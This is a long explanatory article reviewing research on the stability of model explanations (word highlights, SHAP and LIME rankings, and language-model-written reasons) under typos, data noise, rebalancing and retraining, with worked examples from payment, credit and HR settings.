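The cost multiples are the ratios of the models' sizes. BERT has 110 million parameters, so a model with 7 billion is about 64 times as large, and one with 70 billion is about 636 times as large. The multiples are therefore rough estimates of computing work, and a company's bill could look quite different. According to the paper, the multiples also reflect the extra queries that leave-one-out needs, but every model needs the same number of queries, so these cannot change the ratios.

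At face value, moving from an encoder to a small decoder costs 64 times as much and prevents 32 flips in every 100 edited records. Moving to the 70-billion-parameter model costs another ten times as much and prevents fewer than seven more. The evidence for the top tier comes from a single model, Llama 70B. Among the smaller decoders, doubling Qwen from 7 to 14 billion parameters substantially reduced flips on AG News but had almost no effect on the two sets of film reviews.

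The tiers leave out the stability of the decisions, where the decoders did worse. In 1,000 edited records, a company that replaced BERT with Qwen 7B could expect about 328 fewer changed highlights but 31 more changed labels. For a vendor waiting to be paid, a flag that appears or disappears because of a typo is much worse than a highlight that moves. With Llama 70B, the increase in changed labels over BERT is about seven per 1,000.

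### Is it the architecture or the size?

The smallest decoder in the study is 56 times as large as the larger encoder. An early version of the paper called the decoders' advantage "architectural" because Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, which different companies trained, had nearly the same flip rate. That comparison shows only that two decoders of similar size behave alike. The July 2026 version drops the claim and lists as a limitation that the encoders and decoders differ in size as well as architecture.

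Size might explain the whole gap, since flips also became rarer as the decoders grew. The way the models did the task might also explain it, because the decoders followed a written instruction, whereas an encoder needs an output layer trained for the specific labels.

Researchers could separate these explanations using existing models. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same data with the same recipe, but they differ in their training task and in whether each word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. If the decoder in each pair had fewer flips than the encoder, architecture would matter. If both had the same flip rate and it fell as the models grew, size would be the better explanation.

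If larger models give steadier highlights, a company might get that benefit for less money from an encoder with 1 billion parameters, which takes about nine times BERT's computing work instead of 64 times. Weller and colleagues also found that encoders were better than decoders at classification when both had the same size and training, but they did not test explanations.

### When is it still the same word?

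The study's formula compares word positions, so deleting "Vendor" from the start of the payment line would count as a flip, even though the clerk would still see "urgent" highlighted. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they matched words between the two versions, and the paper does not link to any code.

The results fit better with the researchers having compared the top word's position than its spelling. Synonym replacement changed about 12% of words on average in the longer texts, so it must often have replaced the top word. Comparing spellings would have counted each of those cases as a flip, and the rate would have been well above 3%. Comparing positions would not, because a synonym stays where the old word was.

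But a strict comparison of positions doesn't fit the decoders' results for word deletion. Llama 70B had a flip rate of 3.1% on AG News across all six kinds of noise. Even if word deletion had caused all of those flips, it would have changed the top word in only 18.6% of its cases. When a 40-word news item loses four words, a top word in the middle keeps its position only if all four deletions fall after it, which has about a 6% chance. Comparing positions should therefore have produced flips in most word-deletion cases for every model, including Llama. Either the researchers matched words in some other way after deletions, or Llama's top word was usually at the very start of the text, where deletions seldom shift it.

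Extreme confidence could produce a flip rate of zero. If a decoder's reported confidence stays at 1.00 whichever single word is removed, every word scores zero, and the study's tie-breaking rule can pick the leftmost word. The edited text gives the same result, so the explanation doesn't flip, but the highlighted word doesn't explain the label. The researchers mention "peaked" confidence as a possible source of error. They tried to address it by counting only cases where the label stayed the same, but this doesn't help, because a model that confident also keeps its label. The paper doesn't report the share of texts with tied scores, which would show whether this happened.

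To three decimal places, RoBERTa kept its label in all 10,800 cases, including those where a fifth of the words were missing. Weller and colleagues list an accuracy of 93.1% for BERT on SST-2, so even a properly trained encoder misjudges about one clean snippet in 14, and heavy damage should change the label in at least a few close cases. One possible explanation is that nobody had trained RoBERTa's output layer for the task. A model without that training can give almost every text the same label, and its word scores would be little more than noise. Readers cannot rule this out because the paper reports neither the models' accuracy nor how the researchers trained the encoders.

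None of this explains the back-translation result. Rewriting a whole review changes the number and order of its words, yet the top word changed in only 2% to 3% of cases, compared with about 62% for encoders when typing errors were scattered through the text. Zhang and colleagues take the low rates for synonyms and back-translation as a sign that explanations survive edits that keep the meaning. Another possible reason is that the translation step often returned the text almost unchanged. Until someone reports how much the texts changed, a company shouldn't assume that its highlights will survive rewording.

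A smaller test did find an effect from synonyms. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym and explained the results with SHAP. Their similarity score fell by 10% to 14% for BERT and RoBERTa, though for BERT on SST-2 it started at only 0.11 and fell to 0.09. The drop is evidence of some disturbance, but it can't be converted into a flip rate because the score compares explanations of different reviews that share a label, not explanations of the same review before and after editing.

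Whether a synonym counts as a new reason is partly a matter of definition. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) searched for word substitutions that would disturb LIME's explanations of a small encoder without changing its label. In one example, a patient's "vomit" became "puked". When they gave no credit for synonyms and set the similarity threshold at 50%, the search succeeded for 88% of tweets and 98% of symptom descriptions. When they gave credit for synonyms, it succeeded for none of the tweets and 8% of the descriptions. The same credit made little difference under another measure, which gives most weight to the top of the word list. Strict matching can therefore make explanations look much less stable than a reader would find them, though the effect depends on the measure.

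### Other methods and newer models

A test of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model provides the strongest reason to doubt that large decoders always give steady highlights. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, used a relative of LIME that removes words from a prompt and measures how far the model's answer shifts. They added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The overlap was 0.45 for Llama, 0.44 for Claude 2.1 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5. In the Workday study, Llama's top-5 overlap was 0.89 under much heavier noise.

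The two tests differ in several ways. A written answer can change in many more ways than a label, and ten prompts are very few. The method also adds noise. When Dehghani and colleagues explained one unchanged prompt ten times, the word scores varied most for Llama and hardly at all for GPT-3.5, so part of Llama's low overlap would have appeared without any edit. Still, a company that buys a large decoder for its stable explanations gets them only with certain explanation methods and tasks.

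No independent replication of the Workday study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The study tested decoders from 2024 and encoders from 2018 and 2019, and Dehghani and colleagues tested no newer models. The trend with model size gives some reason to expect fewer flips from current models, but it is based on four decoders from two families.

Zhang and colleagues have HR and finance platforms in mind, but every flip rate in their paper comes from reviews and news. This further limits how well the results apply to companies like Workday's customers. A film reviewer states an opinion several times, so a model can still use other telling words if a typo changes one, but a payment request may depend on a single account number.

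## How stable are explanations drawn from business records?

Loan applications and staff files consist mostly of numbers and categories, so their routine inaccuracies are more often a rounded income or a length of service that is a month out of date than a misspelt word. Companies also retrain the model that processes these records, and a language model may turn that model's output into a written reason. Any of these can change the explanation a loan officer or manager reads.

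### Small errors in the figures

Văduva and colleagues tested how small numerical errors affect SHAP explanations. They used three public datasets: 7,043 customers of a telecoms company, 26.5% of whom had cancelled; 1,000 German loan applicants, 30% of whom were bad risks; and 1,470 employees, 16.1% of whom had left. On each dataset they trained four models built from decision trees. A decision tree classifies a record using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above €2,500. A random forest builds hundreds of trees independently and averages their predictions. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build trees in sequence, training each new tree to correct the remaining errors.

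For each trained model, the researchers added errors of about 3% to the numbers in 100 test records. They then scored the explanations with CIES, their index, which gives the top factors the most weight. SHAP can calculate its scores exactly for tree models, without sampling, so an unaltered record gets the same explanation every time. Any change in an explanation therefore came from the altered numbers.

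They also trained each model again on rebalanced data. When few employees leave, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that nobody will. A technique called SMOTE counters this by adding artificial leavers to the training data, each a blend of similar real ones. The average CIES scores were:

| Model | Churn | Churn, rebalanced | Credit | Credit, rebalanced | Attrition | Attrition, rebalanced |
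|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.867 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.821 | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

Random forests scored highest on the churn and credit data, though CatBoost was almost level on credit. CatBoost scored highest on the attrition data, with or without rebalancing. According to the paper's conclusion, both models scored 0.87 or above in every case, but its table lists 0.772 for the random forest on the rebalanced attrition data.

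Some individual explanations were also very unstable, which the averages don't show. On the rebalanced attrition data, LightGBM's stability scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89. A score of 0 means the noise changed the explanation by an amount at least as large as the explanation itself.

The test may have been milder than it sounds. The researchers added noise only to numerical fields, and 13 of the 20 fields in the credit data are categories, which may be why the scores on that data are so high. They also rescaled the numbers before adding the noise, which may have made some errors smaller. Suppose the average income is €3,000 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely incomes vary, is €1,000. If the researchers subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, a common method, an income of €3,100 became 0.1. A 3% error in 0.1 is worth €3, whereas a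 3% error in the income itself would be €93.

The random forests have an advantage partly because small errors barely change their outputs. Their explanations tended to be most stable for the records whose outputs changed least, with a rank correlation of 0.72. For the other three models, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44.

The best model also depended on the explanation method. When Văduva and colleagues replaced SHAP with LIME on the original data, every score fell. On the attrition data, CatBoost dropped from first place to third, and LightGBM, which had been level with the random forest, fell to last with 0.524. LIME's random sampling would have lowered the scores somewhat even without noise, but the study did not rerun LIME on unaltered records to measure this effect.

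Switching from a tree model to a neural network may affect the stability of explanations more than switching between tree models. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used 590,540 online card transactions and compared SHAP's rankings of the factors across 30 random resamples. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.99 for XGBoost, a tree model, and 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. But the two models needed different versions of SHAP, so the explanation method may account for part of the gap.

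### What rebalancing cost

Rebalancing lowered CIES in nine of the twelve comparisons. Outside the attrition data, no score fell by more than 0.06. On the attrition data, LightGBM's CIES fell from 0.936 to 0.700, while its F1 score rose from 0.375 to 0.448. F1 combines the share of people who left that the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

The gain in F1 is easier to judge as a number of people. The test set had 294 employees, about 47 of whom left, so the published accuracy and F1 figures imply these counts:

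| Model | Leavers found, original data | Leavers found, rebalanced data | Fall in CIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 11 | 0.164 |
| CatBoost | 10 | 13 | 0.094 |
| LightGBM | 12 | 15 | 0.236 |
| XGBoost | 13 | 15 | 0.047 |

LightGBM found three more leavers with the same number of false alarms (five), but its explanations became much less stable. CatBoost also found three more, and its explanations lost less than half as much stability as LightGBM's, but it raised three more false alarms. With so few leavers, differences of two or three people could easily be due to chance.

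The random forest's high stability score before rebalancing is worth little to a manager because the model found only 5 of the 47 employees who left. Its accuracy of 83.7% was slightly below what a company would get by assuming that everyone stays.

Rebalancing doesn't always change which factors matter overall. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of factors, averaged over all applicants, for a German credit model before and after SMOTE and found a correlation of 0.96. This is consistent with the small changes in CIES on the same data. The result may not hold for data with a rarer outcome, and an average over applicants can stay the same even if individual explanations become more sensitive to noise.

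Other routine data preparation also affects explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used a random forest that predicted from US census records whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel grouped ages into three, five or ten bands, replaced each exact age with the midpoint of its band, and compared explanations for the same 120 people while keeping the model the same. The version of SHAP in this study relied on sampling, so Patel also reran it on unaltered records to measure how much the scores varied between runs.

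In all six tests, banding changed the score for age more than a rerun did, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the top three factors usually stayed the same. Users would therefore see the change on a screen that shows percentages, but usually not in a list of the top three factors. With LIME, banding had a larger effect than a rerun in only two of the six tests.

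### Does CIES track trust?

Văduva and colleagues present CIES as a measure of credibility and argue that it works better than an index that weights all factors equally. Their evidence is a statistical test comparing the two scores for the same 100 records. The scores differed significantly in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and training method, and CIES was always higher on average.

The test shows only that two formulas give different results. Adding 0.05 to every equally weighted score would also produce a significant difference, but it would not make the score a better measure of trust. The study had no human participants, so it could not show that CIES tracks trust. That would require showing people explanations from before and after the noise was added, asking how much they trusted the system, and checking which index better predicted their answers.

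CIES did not separate the models more clearly either. Averaged over all settings, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.079 with CIES and 0.133 with equal weights. Both indices ranked the models in the same order: random forest, CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost. The weighting would not have changed a company's choice of model, although the agreement makes the ranking more believable.

### A hundred versions of one credit model

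Even if a customer's record stays the same, the reasons given for a prediction can change when the company retrains its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained XGBoost 100 times on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts to predict who would default the next month. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

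The models were almost equally good. Their median accuracy was 79.5%, and a standard measure of how well they separated defaulters from other customers ranged only from 41.3% to 43.6%. Lin and Wang then ranked 79 factors in each model by their total SHAP score, ignoring plus and minus signs, across the accounts:

| Factor | Most common rank | Models with that rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
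| Credit limit | 1 | 96 | 1–2 |
| Two-month payment delay in September | 2 | 93 | 1–3 |
| September bill | 3 | 56 | 3–5 |
| Amount paid in September | 4 | 49 | 3–7 |
| Amount paid in August | 5 | 46 | 4–9 |

Credit limit and the two-month delay took the top two places in 97 of the 100 models. The order below them varied much more. The September bill ranked third in 56 models, and the amount paid in September ranked third in 29. Ranks varied most for factors in the middle of the list. The use of revolving credit in August, for example, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

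Agreement over the whole list was very high, with a Kendall's W of 0.98, but this figure makes the models look more consistent than they are. The five lowest-ranked factors were codes for long payment delays, each of which applied to fewer than 60 of the 30,000 accounts. Factors that rare rank near the bottom in almost every model, so they raise the overall agreement, but a lender learns nothing from them about its main reasons.

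The middle ranks may also look less stable in Lin and Wang's results than they would to a customer. Lin and Wang split each month's repayment status into as many as eleven factors, one for each possible status. An adverse action notice would probably combine them as "payment history", which could rank higher and more steadily.

The study covers one dataset and one kind of model, and it does not specify what the seed controlled. If the seed also decided which accounts went into the training data, the models differed in more than their internal random choices. The reported precision of 86.9% is also wrong. The paper's other results imply about 54%, meaning that nearly half of the customers the models flagged did not default.

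A more important limit is that the ranks are based on totals over many customers. Two models can agree that credit limit matters most overall and still give a particular applicant different reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined individual cases and separated the effect of retraining from that of SHAP's own sampling. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than sampling did on small datasets, such as the German credit data, and less on larger ones.

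The effect of sampling could be large. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the researchers explained the same predictions of one unchanged neural network five times, and the leading factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. In an example from the German data, two runs gave top-three lists with no factor in common for the same confident refusal. High confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation on the other datasets either. Lin and Wang's stable top two factors are therefore reassuring about what drives a model in general, but a lender cannot infer from them that each applicant's notice would stay the same after retraining.

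### Reasons written by language models

The Workday team that studied word highlights also tested written explanations. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) invented an online shop with 200 products and 100 customers, and tested 20 of the customers. A language model received a customer's activity history and a recommended product, and explained why the product suited that customer. The researchers then altered the history and asked the model to explain the same recommendation again.

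They made five kinds of alteration, each at five strengths:

- adding random items, as stray clicks would
- shuffling the order of events
- adding items from categories the customer rarely looked at, as if someone else had used the account
- replacing up to half of the history with items from other categories, to imitate a change of taste
- deleting ratings, dates or categories

This gave 500 pairs of explanations for each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average similarity between the two explanations in a pair was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model scored 0.532 and the two smallest 0.492, a difference of about 8%. The severity of the alterations made little difference. The average was 0.533 for the mildest and 0.524 for the strongest, a fall of 1.7%.

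A score of 0.51 does not mean that the reasons changed half the time. The part of the score with the most weight, which the paper calls semantic similarity, counts shared words. The other parts measure the overlap of key terms, matching runs of words and similarity in length. Suppose a model first writes "Flagged because the vendor wants a fast transfer to an unfamiliar account". Two possible rewrites would get these word-sharing scores:

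| Second reason | Same reason? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is asking for money quickly, to be sent somewhere new | Yes | 0.17 |
| Flagged because the vendor wants a large transfer to an overseas account | No | 0.83 |

Language models often word the same point differently between runs, so the study needed a control in which the models explained the same history twice, but Zhang and colleagues report none. If two explanations of the same history also scored about 0.53, the alterations would have had almost no effect.

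The results for severity make this a serious possibility. If stray clicks were changing the reasons, five should change them more than one. Extending the slight downward trend back to no alteration gives a score of about 0.54, far below the 1 that identical explanations would get. Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an article for business readers, instead interprets the pattern as the models reacting to the presence of a change and not to its size. Both interpretations fit the data, and only a rerun on unaltered histories could decide between them.

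Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY ran such a control on other tasks in *Necessary or Sufficient?*. They asked language models to match clients with financial advisers or to rate the risk of prompts, and to name the three factors that mattered most. They then submitted the same input again. When the models named the factors in their own words, the text across the three positions changed 92.9% of the time on the adviser task and 85.8% of the time on the risk task. When the models had to choose from a fixed list of names, the figures fell to 23.5% and 24.0%.

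Most of the apparent instability was therefore rewording, as when "income" becomes "annual earnings". But nearly a quarter of the positions still changed because the models named different factors or ordered them differently. *CLEV* (2025) found similar variation when GPT judged 100 answers five times each. GPT's verdicts never changed, but it often cited different facts to support them.

Some of the changes in the shopping study also go beyond wording. In one example, a model first justified a skincare product by the customer's interest in beauty products. After the researchers added some sports items to the history, the model also mentioned "active lifestyle preferences". If those items came from someone else using the account, the new explanation partly describes the wrong person.

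A good explanation should change when the alteration imitates a change of taste. If the models could tell new tastes from stray clicks, their explanations should have changed most in this case. But this alteration produced the highest average similarity of the five, 0.512, compared with 0.506 for shuffled events. Either the models didn't distinguish a new interest from noise, or the score was too crude to show that they did.

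The paper's scores for the five severity levels average 0.526, not the reported 0.509, and one significance test assumes 2,500 results although the study had 2,000. The prompt also named the recommended product, so the models were justifying a choice they had not made. The study therefore cannot show whether models' explanations of their own decisions are equally unstable.

According to Workday's article, models "substantially rewrote" their explanations even after trivial changes in the data. The wording did change a lot, but the study does not show that the data changes were the cause, and replacing half of a customer's history is not trivial. The article also concludes that a confident explanation isn't always accurate, which is true, but the study measured neither confidence nor accuracy. The article's advice to test explanations on imperfect data, and separately from the recommendations,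 is still sensible. A closing note discloses that Workday sponsored the research and that the study did not test the workplace examples.

### When several things change at once

All of these effects can occur in the same system. Suppose that in spring an HR department's software lists overtime as the main reason an employee might leave, and in autumn it lists commuting distance. Her circumstances and risk score could be the same both times. Payroll may have corrected her salary record in the meantime. The supplier may also have rebalanced the training data, retrained the model or added a language model to write the reasons.

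The size of the change gives some indication of what it means. If overtime had ranked first by a wide margin across all employees, as credit limit did in Lin and Wang's models, retraining alone would be unlikely to move it from the top of the overall ranking. If another factor replaced it, that would be a reason to ask what else the supplier had changed. A swap between two factors in the middle of the ranking means much less, and new wording may mean nothing unless the software has to name its factors from a fixed list.

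The HR department also has some control over how often explanations change. On the attrition data, CatBoost's explanations changed much less than LightGBM's after rebalancing, and it identified almost as many of the employees who left. Paying for a larger language model to write the reasons is less worthwhile, since a model ten times the size of the smallest raised the similarity score by only 0.04.

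## Why can the reason change when the decision does not?

A decision reduces many influences to one label. The compliance model flags a payment whenever its confidence passes a threshold, so different mixes of influences can produce the same flag.

The highlight can move because the model's output now depends on the words differently, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. It can also move when the model treats the record as before but the explanation method's scoring procedure returns a different result.

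### Near ties

In the payment record, "urgent" led "new" by 0.01. Suppose small edits shift the difference between the two scores at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The top word flips when the shift favours "new" by more than 0.01, or half a standard deviation, and 31% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In general:

flip probability = Φ(−gap ÷ noise)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and the noise is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores.

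| Gap between top two scores | Gap ÷ noise | Noisy copy differs from the original | Two noisy copies differ from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.06 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last column applies when, for example, two clerks type the same request and each makes different mistakes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* tested the formula on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. When the gap between two features' scores was between half the noise and the full noise, the formula predicted flips in 22.7% of cases, and the measured rate was 22.9%. For closer pairs, it predicted 40%, but only 18% flipped. The noise in this test came from retraining, and noise from typos may not follow a bell curve. If nine typos in ten leave the scores unchanged and the tenth changes them a lot, the flip rate cannot exceed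 10%, however close the scores are.

When two factors have nearly equal scores, a small shift in those scores, whether from the model or the explanation method, can change which factor ranks higher. Hwang and colleagues found this pattern when they reran SHAP on unchanged models. The distance between two runs' scores almost never exceeded a random baseline. Yet on their largest credit dataset, changes in the top three factors exceeded the baseline in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. They did not measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations, so near ties are a likely but unproven cause.

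### Very confident models

Confidence cannot rise above 1, so when a model is very confident, removing a word it relies on may barely change its confidence. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited language models that return label probabilities without writing any text, and uses log-odds to illustrate the problem. A label's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the combined probability of all other labels, and they have no upper limit. If two words support the same label, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 could lower a less confident model's probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

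This compression by itself preserves the order of leave-one-out scores, because a larger fall in log-odds always means a larger fall in probability. But it makes the differences between scores so small that trivial disturbances can change their order. At a confidence of 0.9999, removing a word that lowers the log-odds by 1.7 lowers the probability by less than 0.0005. A service that rounds to two decimals would report 1.00 with and without the word.

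SHAP is more exposed because it averages drops from many starting points, some near the limit and some far from it, so calculating it in log-odds can change the ranking. Delaunay found that using log-odds had no consistent benefit on ordinary text. It was better for detecting pairs of words where either was enough for the decision, but worse for detecting pairs where the model needed both.

Sarpong and Commey describe the flat response as a property of the model's behaviour around one input, which any method that looks only at that neighbourhood can miss. The choice of what to measure is part of the explanation method, and it can change the explanation a great deal. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explained the same generated word twice, once using the model's raw score for it and once using its probability. The two lists of the five most important input words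 had an average overlap of only 0.54.

### When the model depends on different things

A factor's influence can change quickly between similar inputs. Suppose a credit model's risk score is a debt figure multiplied by a late-payment figure. An applicant with 0.9 for debt and 1.1 for late payments scores 0.99, and so does one with 1.1 and 0.9. For the first applicant, raising debt by 0.01 adds 0.011 to the score, while raising late payments by 0.01 adds 0.009. For the second, these effects are swapped, so the more influential factor changes from debt to late payments even though the model and the score are the same.

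Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, worked out the general case for image classifiers. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and a gradient explanation points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the explanation a long way. For smooth networks, they proved a limit:

change in explanation ≤ greatest curvature × distance along the surface

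Researchers altered photographs almost invisibly so that the explanation of a dog picture matched that of a cat picture, while the classification stayed the same. They searched for these alterations over thousands of steps, so the result shows how much an explanation can change but doesn't measure the effect of routine noise. Their proof applies better to numerical fields than to text, because a word cannot change gradually.

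A misspelling also changes the tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model processes. A common word such as "urgent" may be a single token, while "urgnet" may become several rare fragments. According to Tran, this is why typos that a reader hardly notices can affect a model. Because the model processes each word in the context of the others, a misspelt "Vendor" can alter the influence of "urgent". In Tran's examples, a doubled space or a typo changed a model's correct answer to a science question into a wrong one. But swapping one word for a similar-looking one could do the same without changing the number of tokens, and Tran does not conclude which property of the edit was responsible.

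Some typing errors also affect the method. If a clerk types "newaccount", leave-one-out removes both words together and gives them a single score. The ranking then changes even if the model handles the missing space perfectly.

### Interchangeable fields and retrained models

When two fields carry the same information, a model can use either. For example, two credit models might each combine a risk reading based on income with one based on the debt-to-income ratio. The first weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and the second weights them 0.4 and 0.6. An applicant whose readings are both 2 gets a score of 2 from each model, but income contributes more to the score in the first and the ratio contributes more in the second.

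Models built from trees in sequence are especially prone to this because once an early tree has used one of two correlated fields, the other has little left to explain in later trees. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports on 50 such models trained on tumour measurements. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order of importance in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2%, because one of them was clearly more important. Correlation causes flips mainly when the fields are also nearly equal in importance. Random forests spread credit more evenly between correlated fields.

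When the reason changes between two trained models, the model itself has changed. Within a single model, how credit is divided between fields depends on the explanation method. Sengupta and colleagues note that many methods treat duplicated fields as independent and divide importance between them arbitrarily. Leave-one-out can give both fields a score near zero, so a tiny disturbance may decide which one ranks higher.

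Equally good text models can also rely on different words, just as the 100 retrained credit models differed in their middle-ranked factors. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained a French language model 100 times to distinguish news from opinion, changing only the random seed. All 100 versions agreed on the label for eight of the ten texts tested. The explanation method always returns the same scores for the same model and text, so any difference between explanations of the same text came from training.

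The researchers compared each model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores. The correlation was typically between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion pieces. Agreement was lower when they compared only the top word, and it fell much more steeply than it did among human readers who highlighted the same texts. A screen that highlights one word therefore shows the part of the explanation the models agreed on least.

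How much an explanation changes also depends on how much of the model a company retrains. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared 100 versions of a model that differed throughout the network with 100 that differed only in the final classification layer. For each version, they listed the seven most important words in a short text. The lists contained only ten different words in total when just the final layer differed, but most of the words in the text when the whole network differed.

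### When only the explanation method varies

LIME and approximate SHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different explanations for the same input. Short inputs need no sampling, and Delaunay's version of SHAP tests every combination of words in texts of up to nine words. Hwang and colleagues examined another source of randomness, the records SHAP uses to fill in "missing" fields. Drawing a new sample of 100 records can change the ranking of factors, which helps explain why the top factor so often changed between their runs.

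Attribution methods that remove words, like the tests of faithfulness, feed the model strange text, so a fall in confidence reflects both the missing word and the broken sentence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows this effect in images, where random masks were enough to change the predicted class even though they left most of the picture visible and did not target anything important. Replacing a word with a placeholder does not avoid the problem because, as Delaunay points out, decoder models never saw that placeholder in pre-training.

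This problem comes from the explanation method, because the live system never has to classify a sentence with a word missing. Leave-one-out makes the same deletions on every run, so it can give the same odd explanation each time. But if a typo elsewhere changes how the model handles the shortened sentence, the highlight can move to another word even though the model handles the full sentence almost the same way as before.

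Self-explanations vary because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Suppose that after "Flagged because of the", the model gives "deadline" a probability of 55% and "account" 45%. Two runs would then give different reasons about half the time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that the output itself can also vary between runs, and that asking for an explanation can influence the decision. A company can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely word, but that only hides how close "account" came to being the stated reason.

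### Finding the source in three steps

A company can locate most of these causes with black-box access. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, separate the variation between repeated explanations of one input from the variation between explanations of similar inputs. A full diagnosis also needs a comparison of methods:

1. Rerun the same explanation method on the identical record. Any change comes from sampling, text generation or a service that does not return the same confidence each time. The random seed has to vary between runs, because a fixed seed repeats the same sample and hides the noise.
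2. Keep the record and the model, and change only the explanation method. If the methods disagree more often than reruns do, the reason depends on how each method defines influence or handles missing words.
3. Keep the model and the method, and change only the input, for example by adding a typo. Doing this with both methods shows whether the flip depends on the method.

Suppose a company tests three systems on several hundred records and counts how often the top factor differs:

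| System | SHAP rerun | SHAP compared with leave-one-out | SHAP after a typo | Leave-one-out after a typo | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 17% | 18% | 3% | SHAP's sampling |
| B | 1% | 4% | 17% | 16% | The model's response to the typo |
| C | 1% | 20% | 17% | 2% | How SHAP scores the altered text |

System A's explanations change almost as much when the same input is rerun as when a typo is added. A company that didn't rerun the unchanged input would wrongly blame the typos. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a rerun when they compared LIME with leave-one-out.

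The result for system B is less certain than it looks, because SHAP and leave-one-out both remove words and could share the same fault. The company can repeat the test using neutral replacements instead of deletions. If the typo still changes the top word about as often, the instability more likely comes from the model than from the explanation methods.

All three steps require the same model version and the same form of request. If the supplier has updated the model, the company needs to run the old and new versions on the same record to isolate the effect of retraining. The form of the request matters because Delaunay found that some models changed their answer when the request included a second question.

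In the payment example, suppose leave-one-out always highlights "urgent" in the original text and "new" in the corrected text, and SHAP scores shift in the same direction. This rules out sampling as the cause, so the change probably comes from the model's response to the typo. That response is small, and it changes the highlighted word only because the two words' scores were nearly tied.

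## Can a stable explanation be wrong, or an accurate one unstable?

In the payment example, the highlight moved from "urgent" to "new" and may have been accurate both times. A stable explanation can also be wrong. A lender could program its screen to show "income" as the main reason for every refusal, whatever the model used.

Few lenders would do this on purpose. Yet in 2018, researchers found that two common methods for explaining image classifiers came close to it.

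### Explanations that ignored the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that mark the parts of a photograph that matter most to a classifier. The marked areas often follow the outline of an animal or object, which makes them look convincing. But an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, produces similar pictures without using a classifier.

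To find out which methods depended on the classifier, the researchers replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the photograph, recomputing the explanation after each step. A classifier with random weights can't recognise anything, so its explanations should look quite different from those of the trained classifier. The explanations from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, however much of the classifier the researchers had randomised.

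In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than guessing, yet Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the label. They compare this with explaining diagnoses from CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

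Looking at the pictures was not a reliable check. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out a bird in the picture produced by a method called integrated gradients, even though the scores, with their plus and minus signs included, no longer correlated with the original ones.

These tests changed the model, not the input as a stability test would. They matter for stability because a method that doesn't depend on the model uses only the input, so it will tend to produce nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs, regardless of the model's outputs.

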